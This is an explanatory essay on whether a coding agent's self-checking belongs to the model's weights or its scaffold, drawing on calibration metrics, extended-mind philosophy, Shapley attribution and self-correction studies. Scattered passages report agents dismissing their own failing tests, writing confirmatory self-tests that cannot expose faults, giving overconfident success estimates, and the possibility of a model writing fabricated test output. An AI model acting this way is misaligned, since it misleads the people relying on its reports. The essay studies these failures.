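# Where an AI agent's self-monitoring lives when it checks its work with tools

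## What does it take for an AI agent to check its own work?

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it act. The program treats some of the model's text as requests to open a file, run a command or search the web. It carries out these requests and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, often without watching each step, so they rely heavily on the agent's self-monitoring, which is its ability to notice its own errors and estimate how likely it is to be right.

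A model without tools can do little more than reread its answer, but an agent can run the code it has just written, look something up, or pass the work to a second model for review. Whether the agent then catches a mistake depends partly on the model and partly on the program that runs the model.

Suppose a hotel's booking program bills four nights for a stay from 30 January to 2 February, which is three nights. The agent receives the complaint, searches the code and finds a function that adds the days left in the arrival month to the day of departure, then adds one. It removes the extra one, writes a test that expects three nights and runs it. The test passes, and the agent reports that the bug is gone.

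The weights are the numbers inside the language model that training sets. They stay the same whatever software runs the model. Everything else in the agent is scaffold: the instructions placed above the complaint, the code that recognises a request to run a test and runs it, the loop that calls the model again, the rule for stopping, and any extra model calls. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that improve both their scaffolds and their weights, makes the same distinction. It uses "trajectory" for the complete log of a run's prompts, model responses, tool calls and tool results. The trajectory of the booking repair would hold the complaint, each file the agent opened, the edit, the test, its result and the closing message. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold. The bare model is the same model questioned directly, with no tools and no loop.

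Many papers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and one word is enough. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what exists before the run begins and "harness" for the software that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two overlap, because the software keeps rebuilding the prompts and tool lists during the run. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harnesses vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent is about 100 lines of code around a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, offers its model 43 tools.

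*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what this layer controls, including what information the model receives, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when execution may stop. The last two are decisions about checking the agent's work.

### One check, six steps

Testing the booking fix looks like a single act. It has six parts, and the model need not perform all of them.

| Step | In the booking repair | Who may perform it |
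|---|---|---|
| Decide to check | Test the edit before replying | Model or scaffold |
| Choose the check | Try 30 January to 2 February, expect three nights | Model or scaffold |
| Run it | Execute the test | Scaffold |
| Read the result | Take "passed" to mean that the edit works | Model or scaffold |
| Revise or stop | Go back to the code, or end the job | Model writes the revision; either may end or prolong the run |
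| Report confidence | "Fixed, 90% sure" | Model or scaffold |

When models decide for themselves whether to check their work, some do so far more often than others. In the TypeScript tasks of *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%, and Gemini Flash never. Those models are no longer the newest, and *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that ten command-line agents checked a complete solution 99.53% of the time. Agents check much less often while they are still working. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a recognisable check followed only 6.2–13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited a file.

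A scaffold can make this decision instead of the model. Aider, one of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, checks for coding errors and failed tests after the model's edits, whether or not the model requests it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in a session, such as when the model stops, and can return a decision. Zhang and colleagues sort the points where a scaffold can intervene by time: instructions at the start, reminders during the work, a gate when the agent tries to finish, and review by a separate model before anyone accepts the result.

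Aider's programmers also chose some of its checks in advance: a syntax check, a compile check and a style checker. None of these could detect a wrong number of nights. Someone has to write a test for that, and often the model does. A test that the agent writes or chooses for its own work is a self-test. The scaffold can still influence it. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the model to assume that its patch is wrong, to restate the exact inputs and outputs that the task requires, and never to take the expected answer from what the current code returns. The model's weights then produce the test with the scaffold's advice, and I doubt that anyone could tell by inspection alone how much each contributed to a good one.

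Running the test falls to the scaffold. A model can write the command, and it can just as easily write a convincing line of output that no program ever produced. Only software outside the weights can execute anything. (A model that merely rereads its patch does the whole check itself, but then no outside evidence comes in.)

Some results need little interpretation. A test program ends with a code for pass or fail, and a scaffold can send a failure straight back to the model. Other results are harder to interpret, as in a case described by Luo and colleagues. An agent wrote a script to wait for a database to start, tried it on an address that included a port number, and got an error that the database "db:5432" did not exist. The message didn't identify the fault, but the model worked out that its own code had stored the host and port as the database's name, and replaced that code. Agents can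 also fail at this step even when they can see the evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same software stage by stage, agents usually dismissed their own failing tests.

The model makes the revisions, but the rule for stopping may come from the scaffold around it. The agent Pi keeps going until its model stops calling tools, with no other limit. Aider sends errors back to the model at most three times by default. In Hermes, from Nous Research, if the model offers a final answer after changing code files and the run contains no fresh evidence of a check, the scaffold starts another round of work instead of ending the run.

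The remaining part of self-checking is reporting confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a repair to a login service. One agent put the chance of success at 72% before any code was written, and another put it at 78% midway through. A reviewer of the finished patch gave 92%, and a reviewer told to look for problems gave 85%, but the patch failed. A model produced all four estimates, but the scaffold determined when and how the model was asked and what it could see. A scaffold could also produce the number itself, for instance by lowering the model's estimate to reflect its past record.

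### What running code, searching and asking another model can reveal

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, separated feedback that a model gives itself from feedback that comes from tools, knowledge sources or other trained models. Current agents get outside feedback mostly from code execution, search and verifier calls, in which a separate model call judges the work.

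Running code shows what a program does on the inputs tried, but not what it does on other inputs or whether the expected answer was right. Suppose the booking function takes month lengths from a table that gives February 28 days. After the repair, a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2028 comes out as one night instead of two. (Before the agent deleted it, the extra 1 added to the count hid this error.) The January test still passes. A leap-year test would expose the error unless the agent worked out the expected answer from the same table.

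That last kind of failure is common. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined engineering programs that agents submitted and that failed the evaluator's checks. In 71 cases, or 28.5%, the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a related habit, which it calls "confirmatory self-testing". Agents had to write programs that judge whether a solution is correct, and some of these programs imposed conditions that the task did not. For eight of the 16 faulty programs it examined, the agent had tested only solutions that already met the unjustified condition, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault.

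Search can supply facts that may be in neither the model's weights nor the project. In one task from Kaddour and colleagues, which was to add a dark-mode policy to a web browser, an agent estimated beforehand that the chance of success was 45%. It said the biggest risk was the exact name of a Chromium setting, which it had no external reference to confirm. The patch failed. Rereading the work can't supply a name like that, but a search might. However, the page a search finds may be out of date, and searching doesn't test what the patch does. For example, a search could confirm that 2028 is a leap year, but not that the booking function allows for it.

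A verifier call can review the whole piece of work and catch a requirement that no test covers. In another task, on the library catalogue OpenLibrary, a reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition an 85% chance of success. A reviewer instructed to find problems read further, found that a later function would still leave the new field out of the response, and gave it 25%. That patch failed too. The method's weakness is that the verdict is also a model output and can be wrong. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed patches by the same model, it predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%. Reviewers were still overconfident when the patches came from a different company's model. Those reviewers could read the code but not run it. The critics in the study by Zhang and colleagues could run their own checks, which combines a verifier call with code execution.

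### Detecting errors, and putting a number on doubt

"Good at checking its work" can mean several things, and an agent may have one without the others.

Error detection is a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent flags wrong work as wrong. Luo and colleagues distinguish a detected error, a missed error, a false alarm on correct work, and a correct pass. The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions that the agent's check exposes. An agent that flagged everything would score 100%, so researchers must also count false alarms. They also need to know whether the work was correct when the check began, before any repair. To determine this, Luo and colleagues replay each trajectory up to that point in a fresh environment and run the official evaluator there. An evaluator's test that the agent does not see is called a hidden test.

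An agent's stated confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate, so about 80% of the runs on which an agent states 80% confidence should succeed. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. For agents, each confidence usually applies to a whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, pairs one confidence $c_i$ with one outcome $y_i$ for each run, or trajectory, where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

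Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ runs into bins of similar confidence. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ runs, it takes the gap between the mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and the success rate $\bar y_b$, and it averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster can expect its best score by stating the true probability:

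$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

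Here $c^+$ is the confidence on the success and $c^-$ is the confidence on the failure. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) prints the formula without the half for ties, so an agent that always states the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5.

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds on five. All ten runs fall into one bin, with mean confidence 0.80 and success rate 0.50, so the calibration gap is 0.30. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, which gives a Brier score of (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.34. All 25 pairings of a success with a failure are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

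Restate every forecast as 50%. The gap vanishes and the Brier score falls to 0.25, but the AUROC stays where it was. Someone who must decide which five patches to reject is no better off. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the general point that a forecaster can push ECE toward zero simply by predicting the overall accuracy every time. For contrast, imagine an agent that gives 70% to its five successes and 30% to its five failures:

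| Forecasts on ten tasks, five successes | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 |

A cut-off at 50% would perfectly separate the bottom-row agent's correct patches from its incorrect ones, even though that agent has the same calibration gap as the one that always states 80%.

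Real agents show the same split. Kaddour and colleagues corrected the GPT reviewer's estimates with Platt scaling, which passes every estimate through one fitted curve, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so it cannot raise the AUROC, which had been 0.58. A scaffold can therefore repair calibration with arithmetic and a record of past results, but improving discrimination requires information about the particular run, from the weights or from an outside check.

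The location of self-monitoring therefore matters to someone who tests only the model. Asking the bare model whether the booking patch is right tests how well it judges a patch by reading it. The answer doesn't show whether the deployed agent would have run a leap-year test, because the scaffold may require one or provide no way to run it. The bare-model test can therefore understate or overstate the agent's ability to catch mistakes. A model that overlooks the February table when reading the patch may find the fault once a scaffold makes it try more dates, while one that would have spotted the table may miss it in a scaffold that accepts its first answer. A company can also replace the scaffold without changing the weights, which leaves the old test result accurate for the model but changes how well the agent catches its mistakes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) holds that agency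 itself comes from the coupling of the model with its surroundings, and what it means for an ability to "belong to" either part is in dispute. However that dispute is resolved, a tester who wants to use a bare-model score as evidence about an agent has to know which of the six steps the scaffold performs.

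## What would it mean for self-monitoring to belong to the weights or to the scaffold?

In the hotel example, the repaired program still miscounts a stay that spans 29 February 2028, because its table of month lengths ignores leap years. Suppose another agent catches this fault before it reports success. We could credit that agent's weights or its scaffold, depending on what we mean when we say an ability belongs to one of them. People can mean at least three things by this.

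People who say that self-monitoring belongs to the weights or to the scaffold may mean the part that holds the information needed to catch an error. To catch a date error, for example, an agent may need the fact that 2028 is a leap year, which might be in the weights, in a prompt or in a file. They may instead mean the part that, when altered, changes whether the agent catches the error. Someone could test this by deleting the instruction to run tests, or by swapping in another model. Or they may mean the part that self-monitoring stays with when the other is removed, for example when a company moves the same model into a new product.

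An agent can have the right information in storage and still fail to recall it. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, gave agents a searchable store for facts that would otherwise drop out of the model's limited view of the conversation. The agents recalled 3.6 to 4.8 of five facts on average, depending on the model. Every fact they missed was in the store, but they read the store only once per run and saw only eight entries, which did not include the missing fact.

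In another of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments, a program searched a store of past actions before each new one, to stop the agent from repeating itself. They fixed the time available for lookups and varied only how fast the store returned results. Redundant actions rose from none with the fastest store to an average of 7.2 out of 12 with a delay of 110 milliseconds, which left no time for a single lookup. The agent lost its check on repetition even though its model had not changed.

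### Cases in which the answers differ

A company could put the same model in two products, one that accepts the model's patch at once and one that makes it test awkward dates. The weights hold the fact about 2028 in both products, but only the second agent catches the February fault, so the difference comes from the scaffold. If the company moves the model back to the first product, the model still knows the calendar, but the agent stops catching the fault. Real models also run in more than one scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, and one Gemma model scored 0.49 on questions about long patient histories in one scaffold and 0.77 in another.

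A verifier that is a second call to the same weights is harder to classify, because the call is part of the scaffold but the judgement comes from the weights. Wang and colleagues likewise count extra calls that summarise old messages as scaffold, even though the same model answers them. If the reviewer spots the February table, the model already had the knowledge needed to spot it when it wrote the patch. Deleting the call lets the fault through. Replacing the weights may also let it through, but that changes both the writer and the reviewer. Moving the scaffold to another model keeps the reviewer's instructions and the requirement to review, but loses the original reviewer's judgement.

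Suppose the hotel now supplies its own test suite, including a leap-year test. The expected answer is in the hotel's files, so the agent can catch the fault even if neither its weights nor its scaffold holds that answer. The fault may still get through if the test is deleted, the scaffold never runs the suite, or the model explains the failure away, as agents in *FeatureArc* usually did with their own failing tests. The suite also exposes the fault to anyone who runs it without an agent. The test doesn't go with the agent to another hotel, so judging the agent by its record at the first hotel would credit it with a check that the hotel supplied.

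### Weights, scaffold or pair

One position is that the weights do the monitoring and the scaffold only supplies tools, just as a doctor who uses a thermometer still makes the diagnosis. On this view, noticing an error requires judging what the right result would be, and only the model can do that, because running a command is mechanical.

However, agents catch some errors without any judgement from the model. When the hotel's leap-year test fails and the scaffold refuses to end the run, the model learns of the error only because the scaffold reports it. Someone who places self-monitoring in the weights can reply that this is the hotel's monitoring and not the agent's, but then "self-monitoring" covers only what the weights do, and the position is true by definition. The position can also mislead buyers. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, an essay on how to assign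 credit in such systems, uses the example of a buyer who wants a mathematics tutor. A model with a calculator gets more sums right than the model alone, so a buyer who hears only that "language models can do arithmetic" can't tell which of the two they need.

The opposite position holds that self-monitoring belongs to the scaffold. On this view, a model's statement that its work is correct is only more output from the same source, so fresh evidence has to come from outside the model. The scaffold controls whether that evidence comes in and whether a failure stops the job. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a general shift of this kind, in which designers move cognitive burdens out of the model's computation and into lasting structures that people can inspect and reuse. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) examines how far this shift can go before an agent needs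 the language model at all, and cites a finding that the scaffold can change a fixed model's benchmark performance by up to a factor of six.

But any test would satisfy a rule that requires one, including the January test. The model usually chooses the dates and expected answers that determine whether a test exposes a fault. The argument from changed outcomes also works in reverse, since changing the model while keeping the scaffold can also change the share of errors caught. When the scaffold's check is a second model call, this position attributes to the software a judgement that came from the weights.

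The remaining position is that self-monitoring belongs only to the weights and scaffold together. On this view, catching an error takes several steps, neither part can perform all of them, and how well one part does its steps depends on the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that a capacity missing from the bare model may arise in the system. Its example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where adding reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Wang and colleagues call an agent's score a property of the pair.

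A score can belong to the model and scaffold together even when the ability behind it does not. A lap time depends on the driver and the car, but a driver who is fast in every car has a skill of their own. Similarly, a model that caught more errors than its rivals in every scaffold would have an ability of its own. Not every ranking is that stable. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. The word "only" is also too strong for an agent whose model would spot the February table by reading. Anyone who holds that self-monitoring belongs to the pair needs to argue that two things working together make one thing that monitors, and philosophers have argued over that step since the 1990s.

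### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that cognition can extend beyond the head comes from Clark and Chalmers's 1998 philosophy paper, *The Extended Mind*. Under their parity principle, something in the world that does a job while a person works on a task is part of that person's cognitive process if we would readily call the same process cognitive had it happened inside the head.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine Twin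 Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook has the wrong street, so he walks to 51st Street. Since the two men are the same inside, what they believe must depend partly on something outside them.

A developer could easily reproduce the Twin Otto case by giving two copies of one model different project notes on month lengths, one correct and one that says February always has 28 days. If each copy relies on its note, the two agents will expect different answers from the same test, even though their weights are identical.

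Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at its contents, and automatically endorses what he finds. They add, less firmly, that he must have consciously endorsed each entry in the past. Khan and Lipizzi apply these conditions to agents. In their account, the store determines how easily the agent can reach information, and the design of the loop determines whether the agent consults it and acts on it. By that standard, a scaffold that runs the test suite before every reply and returns every failure comes close to Otto's notebook, while a suite that the model can skip does not. Endorsement is an odd requirement for a monitor, though, since the agent that automatically trusted its passing January test missed the February fault.

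Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole argument rests on a fallacy. They open by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Two things can affect each other constantly without one being part of the other. Neurons make a muscle contract, for example, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa want anyone who claims that a notebook is part of a mind to give a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes any process cognitive. Their own candidate requires, among other things, that the process involve content whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, does not come from social convention.

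In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that much of the dispute comes from "mutual failures of communication". As quoted in Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017), he says coupling is supposed to make an object "a proper part of some cognitive system", and the object need not be cognitive or noncognitive by itself. A process counts as cognitive if it supports intelligent behaviour. Clark therefore doesn't have to say that a pencil thinks. Similarly, someone who attributes self-monitoring to a model and its test runner together doesn't have to say that the test runner notices leap years. Piredda goes further and denies that there is a fallacy. She argues that once we stop assuming a thinker ends at the skin, we can use the pattern of coupling to determine where the thinker ends, and that objecting to this only restates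 the disagreement.

Piredda also draws a stricter condition from Clark's work, so that not everything that affects the mind counts as part of it. The thinker must produce an output and then take it back in as an input that drives the thinking. A self-test meets this condition because the model writes it and then receives the result. The hotel's test suite doesn't, because the agent didn't produce it.

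Clark's reply answers the pencil example, but the neurons and the muscle are a better example. Piredda replies that both belong to a larger neuromuscular system. That is true, but Adams and Aizawa could accept it and still say that only the muscle contracts. Similarly, everyone can agree that an agent contains a scaffold and still disagree about whether the agent or its model does the monitoring. The demand for a mark of the cognitive doesn't clearly favour the weights either. Adams and Aizawa list personal computers among the devices that process information differently from a brain, and a language model is a program on a computer, so their test might exclude both the model and the scaffold.

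Clark and Chalmers raise another objection to their own view, that real cognitive abilities are the ones a thinker can take anywhere. They have some sympathy for this picture, which they call the "Naked Mind", but they answer that reliable coupling is what matters. A calculator that is always at hand is as good as a part of the brain, which can also fail, in sleep or after an injury. This answer works better for Otto than for agents. Otto keeps the same brain and notebook for years, but a company can change an agent's model one month and its scaffold the next, so neither is obviously the lasting core.

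### What an experiment could settle

Each of the three meanings of "belongs to" can be tested with a different experiment. To find out whether the weights hold the fact about 2028, a researcher can ask the model without its scaffold, or train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. To find out what changes the outcome, the researcher alters one part, keeps the rest fixed and counts the errors caught. To find out what remains after a swap, the researcher moves the model to another scaffold, or the scaffold to another model, and counts again. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) argues that a useful evaluation of one component goes beyond comparing scores and specifies what support the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses, since extra computing or a second attempt can also raise the success rate.

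None of these experiments shows whether the test runner is part of the monitor or a tool that the monitor uses. In 2012, the philosopher David Kaplan proposed an experimental test for such questions based on mutual manipulability. Roughly, a thing is a component of a process if altering the thing changes the process and altering the process changes the thing. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, concluded that this criterion alone cannot decide whether cognition extends beyond the brain. It cannot decide the matter for agents either, because both views of the test runner predict the same results. Someone who thinks the monitoring belongs to the weights can accept that removing the test runner lowers the catch rate and still call it a tool. That position is the agent's version of embedded cognition, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's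 *Extended Cognition* (2019) lists as the more conservative rival to extended cognition. It holds that the thinker relies on the environment, but the environment is not part of the thinker.

If two people agree on what the weights and the scaffold each hold, what each changes and what still works without it, their remaining disagreement about which one "really" monitors looks like a choice of words. Clark and Chalmers deny that their own claim is only a choice of words, because a researcher who thinks of cognition as extended will study different things. That is a fair point about research habits, but an evaluator who considers the scaffold an instrument, and knows how much depends on it, also has good reason to test the whole agent.

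### Dividing a gain between the model and the tests

Even a perfect experiment can leave a question about credit open, for a reason that has nothing to do with words. Suppose that four agents review the same 100 faulty patches. Two use a weak model and two a strong one, and one agent of each kind can run tests. These are invented results:

| Share of errors caught | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
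| Weak model | 30% | 70% |
| Strong model | 60% | 75% |

The strong model with tests scores 45 points higher than the weak model without them. Adding the tests first raises the score from 30 to 70, and the better model then adds 5 points. Switching models first raises the score from 30 to 60, and the tests then add 15 points. Both calculations are correct, but the scaffold appears eight times as important as the model in the first and half as important in the second.

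A common remedy is to average over the possible orders, which gives each part its Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley:

$$\phi_{\text{tests}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(70-30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(75-60) = 27.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(60-30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(75-70) = 17.5$$

These also add up to 45, and they no longer depend on the order. They do depend on a decision to treat the orders equally. The size of the disagreement between the orders is the interaction, which is what both changes achieve together minus what each achieves alone:

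$$45 - 40 - 30 = -25$$

It is negative because the two improvements catch some of the same errors. On the simplest reading, only the tests would catch 15 of the 45 extra errors, only the better model would catch 5, and either would catch the other 25. Whichever improvement is added first gets credit for all 25, while the Shapley value credits each with half. More data could not show how to divide the credit, because either improvement is sufficient without the other.

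The problem disappears when there is no interaction. If the strong model with tests caught 100% of the errors, the tests would add 40 points and the model 30 in either order. Interaction can also be positive. Suppose the weak model writes useless tests and the strong model catches no extra errors until it runs tests, so that three of the agents catch 30% and only the strong model with tests catches 75%. Whichever change comes last then gets credit for all 45 points. Each change has a Shapley value of 22.5 points, although neither improves the catch rate alone. This case best fits the view that only the pair monitors.

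Other ways of dividing the credit have the same problem. Wang and colleagues divide the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold and their interaction. In the first table above, their method gives 25% to the model, 62% to the scaffold and 13% to the interaction. They then report the scaffold's share with the interaction included, which would be 75% here. Adding the interaction to the model's share as well would make it 38%, and the two shares would total 113% because the interaction is counted twice.

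*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) applied Shapley values to real agents with more than two parts, to find what reinforcement learning had improved in models that answer questions by searching. The models from before and after training wrote a single trajectory, dividing four jobs between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and giving the answer. The researchers ran all 16 ways of assigning the jobs, then averaged each job's effect on the score over the 24 orders in which the jobs could be switched to the trained model. Query writing never accounted for more than about a sixth of the gain. In one small Llama model, reasoning accounted for −23% of the gain, meaning that the trained model's reasoning lowered the score on average.

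The shares also depended on how Chandradevan and colleagues scored the answers. Giving the final answer accounted for 38% of one Qwen model's gain under exact matching but −5% under a more lenient rule, because most of what the model had learned about that step was the required format. The shares measured for one model also may not hold for another. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components and found that the interference among them reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

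Many practical decisions don't require dividing the gain between the weights and the scaffold. In the first table, a company that already runs the strong model can expect to gain 15 points by adding tests, and a company that already runs tests can expect to gain 5 by buying the better model. Each figure has one correct value because the company's starting point is fixed.

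## What does a model know about its own errors before it uses a tool?

A model without tools can still reread and revise its answer. If its weights hold enough information to detect errors, this should correct more answers than it makes wrong. Several early papers reported such gains, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced them to other causes.

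In one experiment, models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, then answered again with the review in the prompt. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 of them. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options on that test often sound relevant, and the request for a review may have led the model to choose one of them.

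Some earlier papers used the answer key to decide when to stop the review loop. If the first answer was right, the loop ended, so review could never replace it with a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on the same multiple-choice test rose to 89.7%. But the model didn't have to detect its own errors, and even random guessing improves with another try after each wrong answer and none after a right one.

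Other gains came from unequal comparisons. On GSM8K, copies of a model that debated their answers reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. In a constrained-writing task, an earlier method's review prompt contained useful instructions that its first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

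In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned complaints like these into a standard for testing what a model can do alone. A fair test starts from the model's best first answer, withholds the answer key, and gives the model no information during review that it lacked when it first answered. They surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produced successful self-correction in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check one at a time. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, since models revised well when reliable feedback came from outside but mostly lacked a way to tell that an answer was wrong.

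### Reasoning models and the second look

Developers have since used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they give a first answer. These models do much of their rereading at this stage, so comparing first and second answers doesn't measure it.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested self-correction by planting mistakes in models' solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of a solution. Another model then altered something in the text, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the first model continued from the altered version as if it were its own. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 96.4% of problems normally and 89.3% after the alteration. Llama 3.3 70B,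 which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

R1 could therefore recover from many errors with no tool and no instruction to look for them. But Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be unusually easy to catch. Any careful reader can find a slip that contradicts the problem statement, but rereading may well not reveal a misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer. Recovery can also depend on which model wrote the sabotaged opening. QwQ, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the problems when it had written the opening itself but only 24.0% when a different model had.

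In experiments from 2026, asking models to review their answers in a separate step gave mixed results. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and saw the largest gains on SAT problems, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but can be checked by substitution alone. Revision removed about two-thirds of the first-round errors, and no model spoiled a correct answer on more than 2.1% of the problems. On BBEH and HLE, two collections of difficult questions, models spoiled correct answers on up to 13.25% of the problems.

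Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of compute, so some of the gain may come from trying twice. But a second try alone doesn't explain the SAT results well. Mistral Large solved about 35% of the formulas at first, and an equally skilled fresh attempt should have lost many of them, unless the same formulas were easy both times. Revision lost only 2.1% and gained 32.5%, so the model seems to have checked its answers rather than just tried again.

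Stronger models gained less, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies this formula to 29 open-weight models, including two Llama models that each repaired 35% of their errors. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 17.4% accuracy on GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The 70-billion-parameter model started at 89.3% on yes-or-no reading questions and lost 1.1 points, even though it spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers. With the same repair rate, a model that starts out more accurate must spoil a smaller share of its right answers to break even, and for the larger model the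 limit was 4.2%.

The 25.5-point gain may also fail Kamoi and colleagues' standard, because 17.4% was probably not the best first-answer accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter Llama could reach. Command R7B, a model of similar size, solved 88.0% of GSM8K in the planted-error study. Across the whole study, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang also tested five wordings of the request to reconsider on eleven models. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, though a neutral wording lowered it least. The wording is part of the scaffold, so even a test without tools measures the effect of the scaffold as well as the model's weights.

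### Predicting success

A model might be poor at finding a particular mistake and still have a fair idea of which tasks it can't do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most were only slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, and newer and larger models generally did no better. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve.

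In a second experiment, each model was offered nine tasks, one after another. It earned a dollar for each accepted task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers picked the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting every task or none would earn zero on average, while a model that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve, and accepted only those, would average 50 cents per offer. The models saw the outcome of each task they accepted.

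The models differed in how much they learned from failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's discrimination did not improve, but it became choosier, which can raise profits even when a model ranks the offers poorly. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50% after repeated failures. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given these estimates, so the losses came from the estimates.

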